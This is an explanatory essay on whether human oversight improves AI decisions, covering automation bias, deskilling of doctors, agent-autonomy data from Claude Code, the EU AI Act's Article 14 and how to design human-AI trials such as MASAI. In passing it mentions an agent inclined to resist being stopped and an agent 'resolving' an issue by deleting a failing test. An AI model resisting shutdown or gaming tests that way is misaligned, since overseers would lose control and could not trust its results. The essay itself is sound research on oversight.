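A reviewer might correct 40% of a machine's errors but also change 3% of its right answers to wrong ones. If the machine is right 80% of the time, she adds 8 percentage points to its accuracy and takes away 2.4, a gain of 5.6. If it is right 95% of the time, she adds 2 points and takes away 2.85, a loss of 0.85. She reviews just as well in both cases, but the better machine makes fewer errors for her to correct and gives more right answers for her to spoil. She breaks even when the machine's accuracy is 0.40/(0.40 + 0.03), or about 93%.

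This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. In triage, the machine's errors might be missed emergencies, while a wrong override might only send a healthy patient to hospital. The table covers 10,000 cases and assumes that a missed error is ten times as bad as a wrong override. The last column therefore counts each wrong override as 1 and each missed error as 10.

| Machine's accuracy | Errors corrected | Right answers overturned | Net change in right answers | Net benefit with tenfold cost |
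|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 800 | 240 | +560 | +7,760 |
| 95% | 200 | 285 | −85 | +1,715 |
| 99% | 40 | 297 | −257 | +103 |

The break-even point rises to about 99.3%, so the same reviewer is worth having with almost any machine.

She does not need to review every case. Suppose the 95% machine flags the 10% of cases in which its confidence is lowest, and is right in 70% of those. Out of 10,000 cases, she reviews 1,000, of which 300 are wrong. She corrects 120 and spoils 21, so accuracy rises even if all mistakes count equally. The weakness is that nobody checks the 200 errors among the 9,000 cases the machine did not flag.

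The dermatology trial by Chanda and colleagues provides real rates for the formula. When the assistant was wrong, the physicians ended with the right answer 34% of the time. When it was right, they ended with a wrong answer 10% of the time. At those rates, the break-even accuracy is about 76%. The assistant's own accuracy was well above that, so the physicians scored lower with the assistant than it did alone. They were not quite reviewers, though, because they answered each question before seeing the assistant's answer.

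The rates might also change with a different machine. A reviewer has more reason to look carefully when one case in five contains an error than when one in 100 does. If her attention falls as the machine improves, the formula will overestimate what she adds.

### Automation bias

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews earlier research and describes two kinds of error that people make when they rely too much on a machine. They make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. A doctor who sends a patient home on a chatbot's advice might be making an error of commission. An error of omission is harder for her to notice, because nothing on the screen prompts her to think again.

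The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked annotations suggested by an AI system. People were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work, and when they had a more favourable attitude to AI.

Experts, too, sometimes defer to an AI when it is wrong. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an experiment in which medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue, first alone and then with an AI estimate. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold only 67 times. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a right judgement with a wrong one. Time pressure did not change how often the harmful switches happened, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The paper gives the rate of automation bias as about 7%, or 38 out of 560, but those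 560 include assessments in which the AI was right. The rate when the AI was wrong must therefore be higher.

Other studies have found little or no automation bias. In the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine studies found evidence of it and four did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether someone would reoffend. The four that found none all had experts doing tasks like those in their own jobs. Other studies of this kind did find the bias, but it was much weaker. The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to check the AI's output. This explanation is plausible but only partly reassuring, because an employee who must clear 200 alerts in a morning may also have little incentive to check.

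### Appropriate reliance

An evaluator can measure appropriate reliance by looking only at cases where the person and the machine initially disagree and one of them is right. Chanda and colleagues measure how often physicians who were wrong adopted the assistant's correct answer, and how often physicians who were right resisted its incorrect answer. Someone who always defers to the assistant would score 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second, and someone who never listens to it would score the reverse.

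The physicians scored about 64% and 65%. They were using some judgement, but they missed more than a third of the chances to improve and gave up a right answer in more than a third of the cases where the assistant was wrong. The assistance turned 110 wrong answers into right ones and 23 right answers into wrong ones, but a hospital that saw only the rise in average accuracy would not know about the 23 new errors.

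When at least one citation seemed to support a correct answer, physicians who had been wrong adopted it in 93 of 121 cases. Without such a citation, they adopted it in 17 of 50. Citations seemed to make physicians too trusting when the assistant was wrong, but they were also associated with better decisions when it was right. Removing them might therefore do more harm than good. Chanda and colleagues would rather test designs that tell the physician whether a source proves the answer or only covers the same subject.

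The figures on resistance are imprecise because they come from only 48 decisions. The trial also had no group that reconsidered its answers without the assistant or with a textbook instead, so some of the 110 corrections might have come from a second look at the question rather than from the assistant.

Explanations have mixed results in helping people judge a machine's answers. According to *Trusting the Tool*, they can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the task. For example, a proof is easy to check if a reader can follow it line by line, whereas a doctor checking a diagnosis may have to redo most of the work. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

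Another remedy is to make people decide before they see the machine's answer. *Trusting the Tool* counts this among the "cognitive forcing" methods that reduce over-reliance. But deciding first takes more time, and people who have committed to an answer may become too reluctant to change it.

Whether doctors see the AI's opinion before or after forming their own may matter less for their final score than for how much they rely on the AI. *AI Consilium* summarises a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, which tested AI as a first opinion and as a second opinion. Both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but the doctors working with the AI did not clearly do better than the AI alone. An earlier trial by Goh and colleagues on managing patients' care had a similar result, and the physicians using GPT-4 also took longer. These trials are consistent with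 the average finding of the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. They show that AI helps doctors but leave open whether doctors improve on what the AI does alone.

### Whether people lose the skill to check

A reviewer can catch errors only while she can still do the task herself. The best-known evidence that AI might erode this ability comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma.

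At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system for spotting growths during colonoscopy, which was then active on some days and off on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors were very experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. They detected growths in 28.4% of the 795 examinations before and 22.4% of the 648 after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

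In the later period, examinations with AI had a detection rate of 25.3%. The AI appears to help when this rate is compared with the 22.4% on days without it, but not when compared with the 28.4% from before anyone used it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of such systems because the doctors in the control group had also got used to AI. This matters for any joint test, since augmentation is defined by the score of the person alone, which may itself have changed. But Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that nobody can apply the idea to earlier trials without checking whether their control doctors had used AI.

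The study was observational, and critics have offered other explanations for the fall. Venet Osmani, quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. Poland had suspended its screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from the waiting list. Busier doctors may have been more tired or had less time, or the new patients may have differed from the earlier ones. Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience would lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. Zhou adds that the study did not record how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect what they find.

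The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But they found no change in the number of advanced adenomas per examination, so it is unclear how much the fall would have harmed patients.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a published letter on the study, prefer the term "skill reallocation". If a machine reliably spots growths, doctors may practise that less and give more attention to exposing the whole bowel surface or deciding what to do about a growth. This is harmless as long as the machine works. To prepare for when it doesn't, they want hospitals to schedule regular practice with the AI switched off and to audit doctors' performance with and without it. Budzyń and his co-authors, in their reply to van de Sande and colleagues and other correspondents, describe their own study as meant to generate hypotheses and call for trials to establish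 whether the effect is real.

A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study.

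| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Afterwards, their performance returned to its starting level, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. For the experienced group, the confidence interval allows a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The trial was not randomised either, and three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

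The two studies may also have measured different things. The Polish doctors switched between days with AI and days without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. A doctor who expects to have AI again tomorrow may look less carefully today without having lost any skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study, so a general claim that doctors lose their skills would go well beyond the evidence. Mori told *Scientific American* that more studies are needed and that there is no established remedy.

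### How much people check long-running agents

A doctor decides one case at a time, while a programmer who uses an AI agent may hand over a whole task and check on it occasionally. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed records of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and of other companies' software that runs on its models.

Claude Code still works mostly in short stretches. Half of all stretches last less than about 45 seconds before the agent finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The longest, roughly one in 1,000, grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

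By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned off these approvals in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its stretches of work compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving every step to watching and stepping in when needed.

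That reading is reasonable, and approving every step may have been a weak check if users clicked through without looking. But experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which go wrong more often. An interruption also doesn't always mean that someone has caught an error. In Anthropic's data, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

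Claude Code also stops on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Human control therefore depends partly on how readily the agent asks, which evaluators can test without users. Such requests give little protection against an agent that doesn't recognise its mistake or is inclined to resist being stopped, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

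In the other companies' software, 73% of the agents' actions appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. The share was 87% on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex, where a mistake may be harder to spot. Only 0.8% of actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible.

Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026), part of a series on how people use Claude, covers one week in February. Unlike researchers who compare scores, it defines augmentation as collaborative interaction in which the AI complements the user. By that definition, 53% of conversations on Claude.ai were augmentation, compared with 52% in November 2025, according to the trade publication PPC Land. Automation fell sharply over the same period in the data from software that runs on Claude, but PPC Land attributes this to a change in how workflows were classified. Trends in these figures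 may therefore reflect changes in classification as well as in people's behaviour.

Claude itself assigns the labels, and for privacy reasons Anthropic's researchers cannot read the underlying records to check them. In other companies' software, the researchers see single actions rather than whole sessions, so they may miss a person who reviews the result later. The figures cover one company's customers, and software engineering makes up nearly half of the agents' actions. The figures also end in February 2026, before several more capable models came out.

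Even perfect labels could show only that a person was present, approved an action or changed the agent's course, which would not settle whether the person still makes a difference. To calculate the effect of a user's checks on an agent's work, an evaluator would need to know how many of the agent's errors the user corrected and how many good actions the user stopped. Someone would first have to establish which actions were right.

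### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in recruitment, credit scoring and policing. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The oversight measures must suit the risk, the context and the system's autonomy. A provider can build them into the product or specify them for the organisation that uses it.

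The people in charge of oversight must be able to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias, which Article 14 mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or stop it safely

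The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. In general, nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. A separate provision, Article 26, requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

None of this applies yet. The main duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026), they will now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

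### Oversight without better decisions

Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch and no limit on how many correct answers she may overturn. An organisation could train its reviewers, give them a stop button and still end up with less accurate decisions than the machine would have made alone. The failed warnings in the essay experiments suggest that awareness of automation bias may not help much either.

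The power to override an AI also makes little difference if people are afraid to use it. Allan Tucker, another expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, points out that a doctor who overrules an AI may have to defend that decision if it turns out badly, so agreeing can seem safer. Tucker also worries that people expect a human to oversee AI decisions, while the experts who do so may be putting in less effort because of the AI. A rule that relies on such an overseer could make matters worse if it reassured the public about a weak system and gave the organisation someone to blame when the system failed, a position much like that of the Uber safety driver.

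The best reply is that accuracy is only one purpose of oversight. A person who is refused a loan may want somebody to take responsibility for the refusal, explain it, and reconsider it in light of facts the machine never had. A bank cannot meet this demand by showing that its system is right 95% of the time. On this view, a human decision-maker can be worth some loss of accuracy, just as a court hears a defendant even when the evidence looks overwhelming.

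This justifies oversight only by people who can take responsibility for a decision and give the applicant a fair hearing. A clerk who has 30 seconds per case and can't see the reasons for a refusal can do neither. It also doesn't require a person to approve every decision in advance. A bank could let the machine decide and give each refused applicant the right to a full review by someone with the time and authority to reverse the result. If applicants who ask for a review have been wrongly refused more often than the rest, the reviewer will find more errors per case and overturn fewer correct decisions, as she did with the cases the machine flagged. The bank would still have to look for mistakes among the people who never appeal, some of whom won't know that anything went wrong.

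## How to test people and machines together

To find out whether its reviewers improve on a machine's decisions, a bank or hospital has to run an experiment. Kulveit and colleagues sketch one for software engineering, in which participants fix real issues (reported faults and requests) from open-source projects on GitHub. The evaluator compares four arms, or conditions:

- a programmer alone
- an AI system alone
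- a programmer and an AI system working together live
- a programmer and an AI system working in turns, for example with the AI drafting a fix that she edits later

They chose software partly because the tools record what everyone does and there are many developers of differing skill to recruit. The proposal is only a paragraph long, so anyone who wanted to run the test would still have many decisions to make.

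### Users, task and losses

The evaluator first decides whose performance the test should predict. A volunteer who has maintained a project for years and a new employee who has never seen its code may both fix bugs, but an AI system might help one and slow down the other. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which draws on medicine, psychology and economics for its 33 guidelines, recommends describing participants by their expertise in the field and their experience with AI.

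*Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (Choong, Greene and colleagues, 2026) presents a worksheet from the US standards agency NIST and Carnegie Mellon University that can help evaluators define the task and the losses. Experts use it to record the use case, the sector, the direct and indirect users, the intended outcomes, the expected good and bad effects, and the metrics. In the software test, the programmers are the direct users, and the people who later run the software are the indirect users. A security hole that gets through review would be a serious loss for the indirect users. An evaluator who names that loss at the start will see that counting resolved issues is not enough, and can ask a security specialist to inspect the fixes.

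Real issues make the task realistic. But once a project has fixed an issue, the fix is public, so the AI may have learned it in training and a participant may find it with a search. The evaluator could use unfixed issues instead, but then someone has to work out what a correct fix would look like.

### The arms

A programmer working without an AI assistant still has other tools. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 experts who had run or were running uplift studies. One pointed out that programmers had automatic code completion before they had AI assistants, so any measured benefit is relative to whatever the control group has. If a company already uses code completion and is considering adding an AI agent, the control group should keep code completion. If the company wants to know what all its AI tools contribute together, the control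 group must work without any of them.

The guidelines also recommend giving everyone the same interface, with the AI features turned off for the control group. Otherwise, researchers could mistake the benefits of a more convenient editor for benefits of the AI.

The AI-only arm needs no participants, but someone still has to write the AI's instructions. If an expert spends a day perfecting them, that arm includes human help that the company's own programmers might not be able to give. A fairer comparison would give the AI little more than the text of the issue. The AI should also attempt each issue several times, because its answers vary.

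Most of the studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed compared people who had access to a language model with people who did not. That design can establish augmentation. An evaluator also needs an arm in which the machine works alone to establish synergy, and separate arms for people and machines working together live and in turns to learn which is better.

### Random assignment

If programmers could choose their arm, those who already worked well with AI would probably choose to use it, and the result would reflect their skill as well as the system's. Random assignment prevents this, but chance can still put more experts in one arm. For trials with fewer than 500 participants, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends first grouping people by their measured expertise and experience with AI, then randomly assigning them in small blocks within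 each group. For example, of every six experienced programmers who enrol, two would go to each of the three arms that involve people.

Alternatively, every programmer can work in all three arms, on different issues. This requires fewer people, because each programmer serves as her own comparison. But what she learns from the AI on Monday may help her when she works alone on Tuesday. The evaluator also couldn't tell which arm had changed her skills, so separate groups are better for measuring how well programmers later work without the AI.

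Colleagues who sit together may share tips or even answers, so the evaluator can assign whole teams instead of individuals. This requires more participants because members of a team tend to resemble one another.

### What to measure

Kulveit and colleagues propose the first three kinds of measure below for the software test. The fourth comes from their longer list for joint evaluations in general.

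| Kind of measure | What the evaluator records | How to observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Task result | Issues resolved, code quality, time taken | Automated tests, code reviewers, time stamps |
| Appropriate reliance | Correct suggestions accepted and wrong ones overridden | Logs of each suggestion and what the programmer did with it |
| Later unassisted skill | Change in how well she works alone | Separate problems without AI, before and after |
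| Sense of control | Whether she felt that she directed the work | Questionnaire, perhaps with an interview |

Reviewers may judge code differently if they know that an AI helped write it. The evaluator should therefore remove names and other clues, shuffle the submissions, and check that different reviewers give similar scores. A reviewer may still recognise an AI's style.

Logs record whether a programmer accepted a suggestion, but not whether she was right to accept it. To score reliance, the evaluator has to test the suggested code separately. The evaluator also has to compare each suggestion with the final code, because the programmer may accept a faulty suggestion and repair it later.

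Measuring later skill requires a comparison group because everyone gets some practice. If programmers who used AI improve from 50 to 54 points and those who worked alone improve from 50 to 60, the AI users have learned something, but 6 points less than they probably would have without it. A test on the same day is also weak evidence of how a year of use would affect their skills.

Users care about feeling in control, but that feeling is poor evidence that they are. The writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed felt fully in control while an assistant was steering their essays. If a system might influence what its users consider good, the evaluator also has to record the users' values before they start using it.

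### The analysis plan and the number of participants

With several arms and measures, at least one result is likely to look impressive by chance. If an evaluator makes 12 independent comparisons and accepts a 5% risk of a false positive in each, the risk of at least one false positive is about 46%. To avoid this, she publishes a plan before she collects any data, naming the main measure and comparisons and explaining which participants she will exclude and why. In the software test, the plan should define synergy as the pair beating both the programmer alone and the machine alone, so that nobody picks the comparison after seeing the scores.

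The plan also fixes the number of participants. For a comparison of two averages, the approximate number needed in each arm is

n = 2(z₁ + z₂)² / d².

Here d is the smallest difference worth detecting, in standard deviations. The value of z₁ depends on the accepted risk of a false positive, and z₂ on the chance of detecting a real difference of size d. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a threshold of 0.005 for new claims, much stricter than the usual 0.05, and a d of 0.3 to 0.4 if there is no better estimate. With that threshold and an 80% chance of detection, z₁ is 2.81 and z₂ is 0.84. If d is 0.4, then

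n = 2 × (2.81 + 0.84)² / 0.4² ≈ 167.

The three arms with people would need about 500 programmers in total to detect a difference of two issues resolved per programmer, assuming a standard deviation of five. Detecting a difference of 1.5 issues (d = 0.3) would require nearly 900. Testing whether AI helps beginners more than experts would require about four times as many people.

Few studies are that large. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110 participants. A study with 110 people split into two equal groups would have just over an even chance of detecting a d of 0.4 at the usual threshold, and less than a one-in-four chance at the stricter one. The stricter threshold is meant to stop false positives from setting precedents in a young field. But in a study of misuse, missing a real danger may be worse than raising a false alarm, so a looser threshold would be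 reasonable as long as the evaluator chooses it in advance.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) rejects this approach. After trying their protocol on volunteers, the researchers concluded that uplift studies should aim to describe in rich detail how AI changes what people do, and that formal hypothesis tests make no sense for them. They argue that nobody currently needs a single yes-or-no answer from such studies. But a developer deciding whether a model has crossed a risk threshold does face something close to a yes-or-no question, and detailed notes on a few volunteers cannot show how often people succeed. Description is still useful, since Bean and colleagues had to read conversations closely to understand why patients did badly, but a large trial can record conversations too.

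### Three tiers of testing

A trial with 500 programmers is too expensive to run for every version of a model, so Kulveit and colleagues reserve real participants for the last of three tiers of testing, after standalone tests and tests with simulated users.

Testing an AI system alone is enough when no person will take part in the work, or when a failure would rule the system out no matter who used it. For example, a coding assistant that leaks passwords can be rejected without a trial with programmers. But when standalone tests are used for screening, the pass mark should be low enough to include systems that are mediocre at solving problems alone, because people can narrow or reverse the performance gap between two assistants, and a mediocre system might still help people well.

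Simulated users can help a developer compare early designs, such as an assistant that asks questions before it writes code and one that asks them afterwards. They can also expose faults in the test itself. An expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested using AI agents in pilot studies to find such faults. For example, an agent might "resolve" an issue by deleting the failing test.

Tests need real participants when a system is close to release and its results depend on its users. They also need them in a field that has had no joint test before, because nobody yet knows how well people do without AI or what a realistic simulation would look like. A developer might screen 20 designs, test five of them with simulated users, and run a trial of the best one with real people. If the earlier tests predict trial results poorly, the best design may never reach the trial. Occasionally running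 a trial of a design that the simulation ranked low would help check for this.

### When to trust simulated users

The main arguments for simulated users are cost and speed. A developer can run thousands of conversations overnight, repeat them with a new model, and test situations that would be too long or risky for volunteers. The simulated users in the medical trial and in ChatBench were disappointing, but training on real conversations considerably improved ChatBench's.

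*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) examines how researchers justify using language models in place of human participants. Many show that a model reproduces some known human results, then assume it will also be right about a related question. The largest comparison the paper discusses, by Cui and colleagues, repeated 156 published experiments with simulated participants. Depending on the model, the simulations reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects. But they also gave significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people.

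These error rates would be a serious problem for a developer. If 20 of 100 possible changes to an assistant really made a difference to users, a simulation at the upper end of both figures would detect about 16 of them, but would also report an effect for about 66 of the other 80. Fewer than one in five of the reported effects would be real. Cui and colleagues studied psychology and management experiments, so the rates for software could be quite different, but a developer would have to measure them to know.

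Hullman and colleagues consider such simulations useful for exploring ideas and improving a study's design. To confirm a result, they prefer statistical calibration, which uses a smaller group of real people to correct the simulation. In a simple version, 100 real programmers average 52 points and simulated versions of them average 68, so the simulation overestimates their average by 16 points. If another 1,000 simulated programmers average 70, the corrected estimate is 70 − 16 = 54.

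This removes the bias if the 100 people are a random sample of the population the simulation represents. Whether it also saves money depends on how closely simulated scores track individuals' real scores. Suppose real scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and simulated ones 16. Testing the 100 people alone gives a standard error (the typical error due to sampling) of 2 points. If the gap between a person's real and simulated scores has a standard deviation of 12, calibration reduces the standard error to about 1.3, roughly the same as testing 235 people without the simulation. If the gap has a standard deviation of 20, the standard error is about 2.1, slightly worse than without the simulation.

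For a joint test, the 100 people must work with the same AI system as the simulated ones. Simulated users can therefore make a trial smaller, but a new system still needs some real participants. Even for early design work, a developer should first check whether the simulation makes the same kinds of mistakes as real users and ranks designs in the same order. Kulveit and colleagues warn that current simulations probably underrepresent fatigue, emotion, cognitive biases and the diversity of real users.

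### What goes wrong in uplift studies

Paskov and colleagues conducted their interviews in July and August 2025, covering 16 studies, three of which the researchers did not expect to publish. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, so the findings mainly reflect the experience of outside researchers.

**Models that change during the trial.** One expert noticed that the same model had begun to refuse many more requests, and the earlier version was no longer available. If an update affects every participant equally, evaluators can still compare the arms, but the results describe a changing system. The problem is worse if, say, most people in the live arm take part in March and most in the other joint arm take part in May, because evaluators could then mistake the update's effect for an advantage of one way of working. Evaluators can run the arms at the same time and ask the developer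 to keep a fixed version available, but the developer may not agree, and in a long trial that version may be out of date when the results appear.

**Control groups may use AI anyway.** If 30% of the programmers in the control group secretly use AI and benefit as much as everyone else, the test will measure a true gain of two issues as 1.4. To detect the smaller difference, the evaluator needs about twice as many people, 340 per arm instead of 167. Experts suggested monitoring, restricted laptops, blocked websites, and an "amnesty" at the end, when participants can admit to breaking the rules without penalty. Paying people for good results makes the test more realistic but gives the control group a reason to cheat.

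The main analysis should keep everyone in the arm they were assigned to, including people in the control arm who used AI anyway. These may be the people who found the work hardest, in which case dropping them would make the control group look too good. The evaluator can then divide the measured gain by the difference in AI use between the arms. In the example, 1.4/0.7 recovers the gain of two issues, provided that everyone in the AI arm used the AI and that being assigned to it had no other effect.

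**Uneven skill with AI.** One expert expected a novice to gain little from AI at first but perhaps much more after six months of learning to use it. Evaluators can measure participants' skill with AI beforehand, balance it between the groups, or train everyone. Training makes the groups more alike, but the result then applies to trained users. That may be appropriate for a study of misuse, since a determined attacker would take the time to learn, but it would be misleading for a chatbot that the public will use without training.

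Specialists are expensive to recruit, which keeps samples small. One study of legal work used law students because practising lawyers cost too much. A shared library of tasks would let several teams combine their results. Scoring intermediate steps also helps when few people finish, as it did in the virus trial by Hong and colleagues, where only nine people completed the core tasks. Companies often introduce new tools in stages. If they chose at random which offices get a tool first, researchers could compare hundreds of people doing their ordinary work.

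Participants also know whether they have AI, which may affect how hard they try. The evaluator can hide who had AI only from the people who grade the work. This is a problem for a researcher who wants to isolate what the model contributes. But a company that wants to predict its own results may be happy to include the effect of its employees' enthusiasm, since they will also know about the AI at work.

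Many of the remedies have drawbacks. Tighter control makes the cause of a difference clearer but the work less realistic. A longer trial gives a better picture of the model, but the model may no longer be in use when the trial ends. Paskov and colleagues therefore recommend basing policy decisions on several studies with different designs.

### The MASAI trial

Researchers in Sweden ran a much larger joint test in breast screening. In the MASAI trial, they randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard or AI-supported screening between April 2021 and December 2022. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results.

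In the standard screening arm, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other arm, AI software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists detect suspicious findings.

Because most mammograms in the AI arm had one reader instead of two, the researchers planned an early safety check. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, it covered the first 80,033 women and found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.1 without, which the researchers took as evidence that detection had not fallen.

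The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. This is a good measure of a joint system because it counts the cancers that the radiologists and the software together missed. Sensitivity is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it cleared. The detection rates in the table come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel.

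| Outcome | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI support also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is at most a set margin worse than the old one, in this case 20%. The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is below 1.20, so AI-supported screening passed. But the interval includes 1, so the true effect could be anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*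 claims more in its headline than the trial established.

The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031). But while AI-supported screening found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Later screening would probably have found some of the extra cancers, and some might never have caused harm. The expert panel thinks the benefit is real because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Sensitivity also rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which have not spread into surrounding tissue. Longer follow-up would help show how many women benefited from earlier treatment.

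MASAI had no arm in which the software decided alone, so it can't establish synergy. It also changed both the number of readers and the information they had, so a hospital can adopt the whole arrangement on this evidence but can't tell what would happen if it kept the scores and switched off the detection support. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a different arrangement, used in the ScreenTrustCAD study. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and a high AI score sent the mammogram to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it.

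The software has also changed since MASAI, which used version 1.7. In a later study of past mammograms, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. Under the MASAI rule, more of these cancers would now get two readers. But radiologists who learn that low scores have become more reliable may look less carefully at mammograms that have them. A standalone test like this one can quickly detect the shift in scores, but it cannot measure how radiologists will respond.

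### What regulators ask for

IMDRF's good-practice principles for medical devices cover much of what MASAI did. When assessing the human-AI team, manufacturers should consider the users' skills, how well they understand the output and its limits, how much the device does on its own, and reasonably foreseeable misuse. Test plans should be statistically sound and include use by the team under clinically relevant conditions, with attention to important patient subgroups. After release, manufacturers should monitor the device and manage the risks of retraining it, so they should examine a change like the one from version 1.7 to 2.1.

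The principles do not require a randomised trial or a machine-alone arm, so a manufacturer could claim to follow them after either a trial with 100,000 patients or a small study with a few doctors. Regulators are developing more detailed guidance. In MHRA's *Transparency for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2024), the US, Canadian and UK regulators set out further principles that build on the one about the human-AI team. IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), which was still a draft in April, covers the whole life of a device and lists common evaluation metrics.

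Choong and colleagues applied the worksheet to financial services, although their work is research and does not bind any bank. Experts from the sector used it to describe six uses of AI, such as preparing reports of suspicious activity. The researchers then used a language model to help expand these into 107 detailed test scenarios, and people checked the results at each stage. The medical principles concentrate on the device, its users and the patient, while the worksheet also covers indirect users and negative effects. For suspicious-activity reports, these could include harm to an innocent customer whose account the bank reports. NIST has also run an evaluation called ARIA that combined model testing, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) and field testing. These resemble the three tiers, except that red-teaming replaces simulated users.

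A full joint test would be harder to run in a bank than in a screening programme. Within about two years, the Swedish researchers could count the cancers that screening had missed. A bank may never learn whether a customer it reported was laundering money, or how many launderers it failed to report. To measure appropriate reliance, an evaluator would probably have to mix invented cases with known answers into the analysts' ordinary work, and make them realistic enough to go unnoticed.
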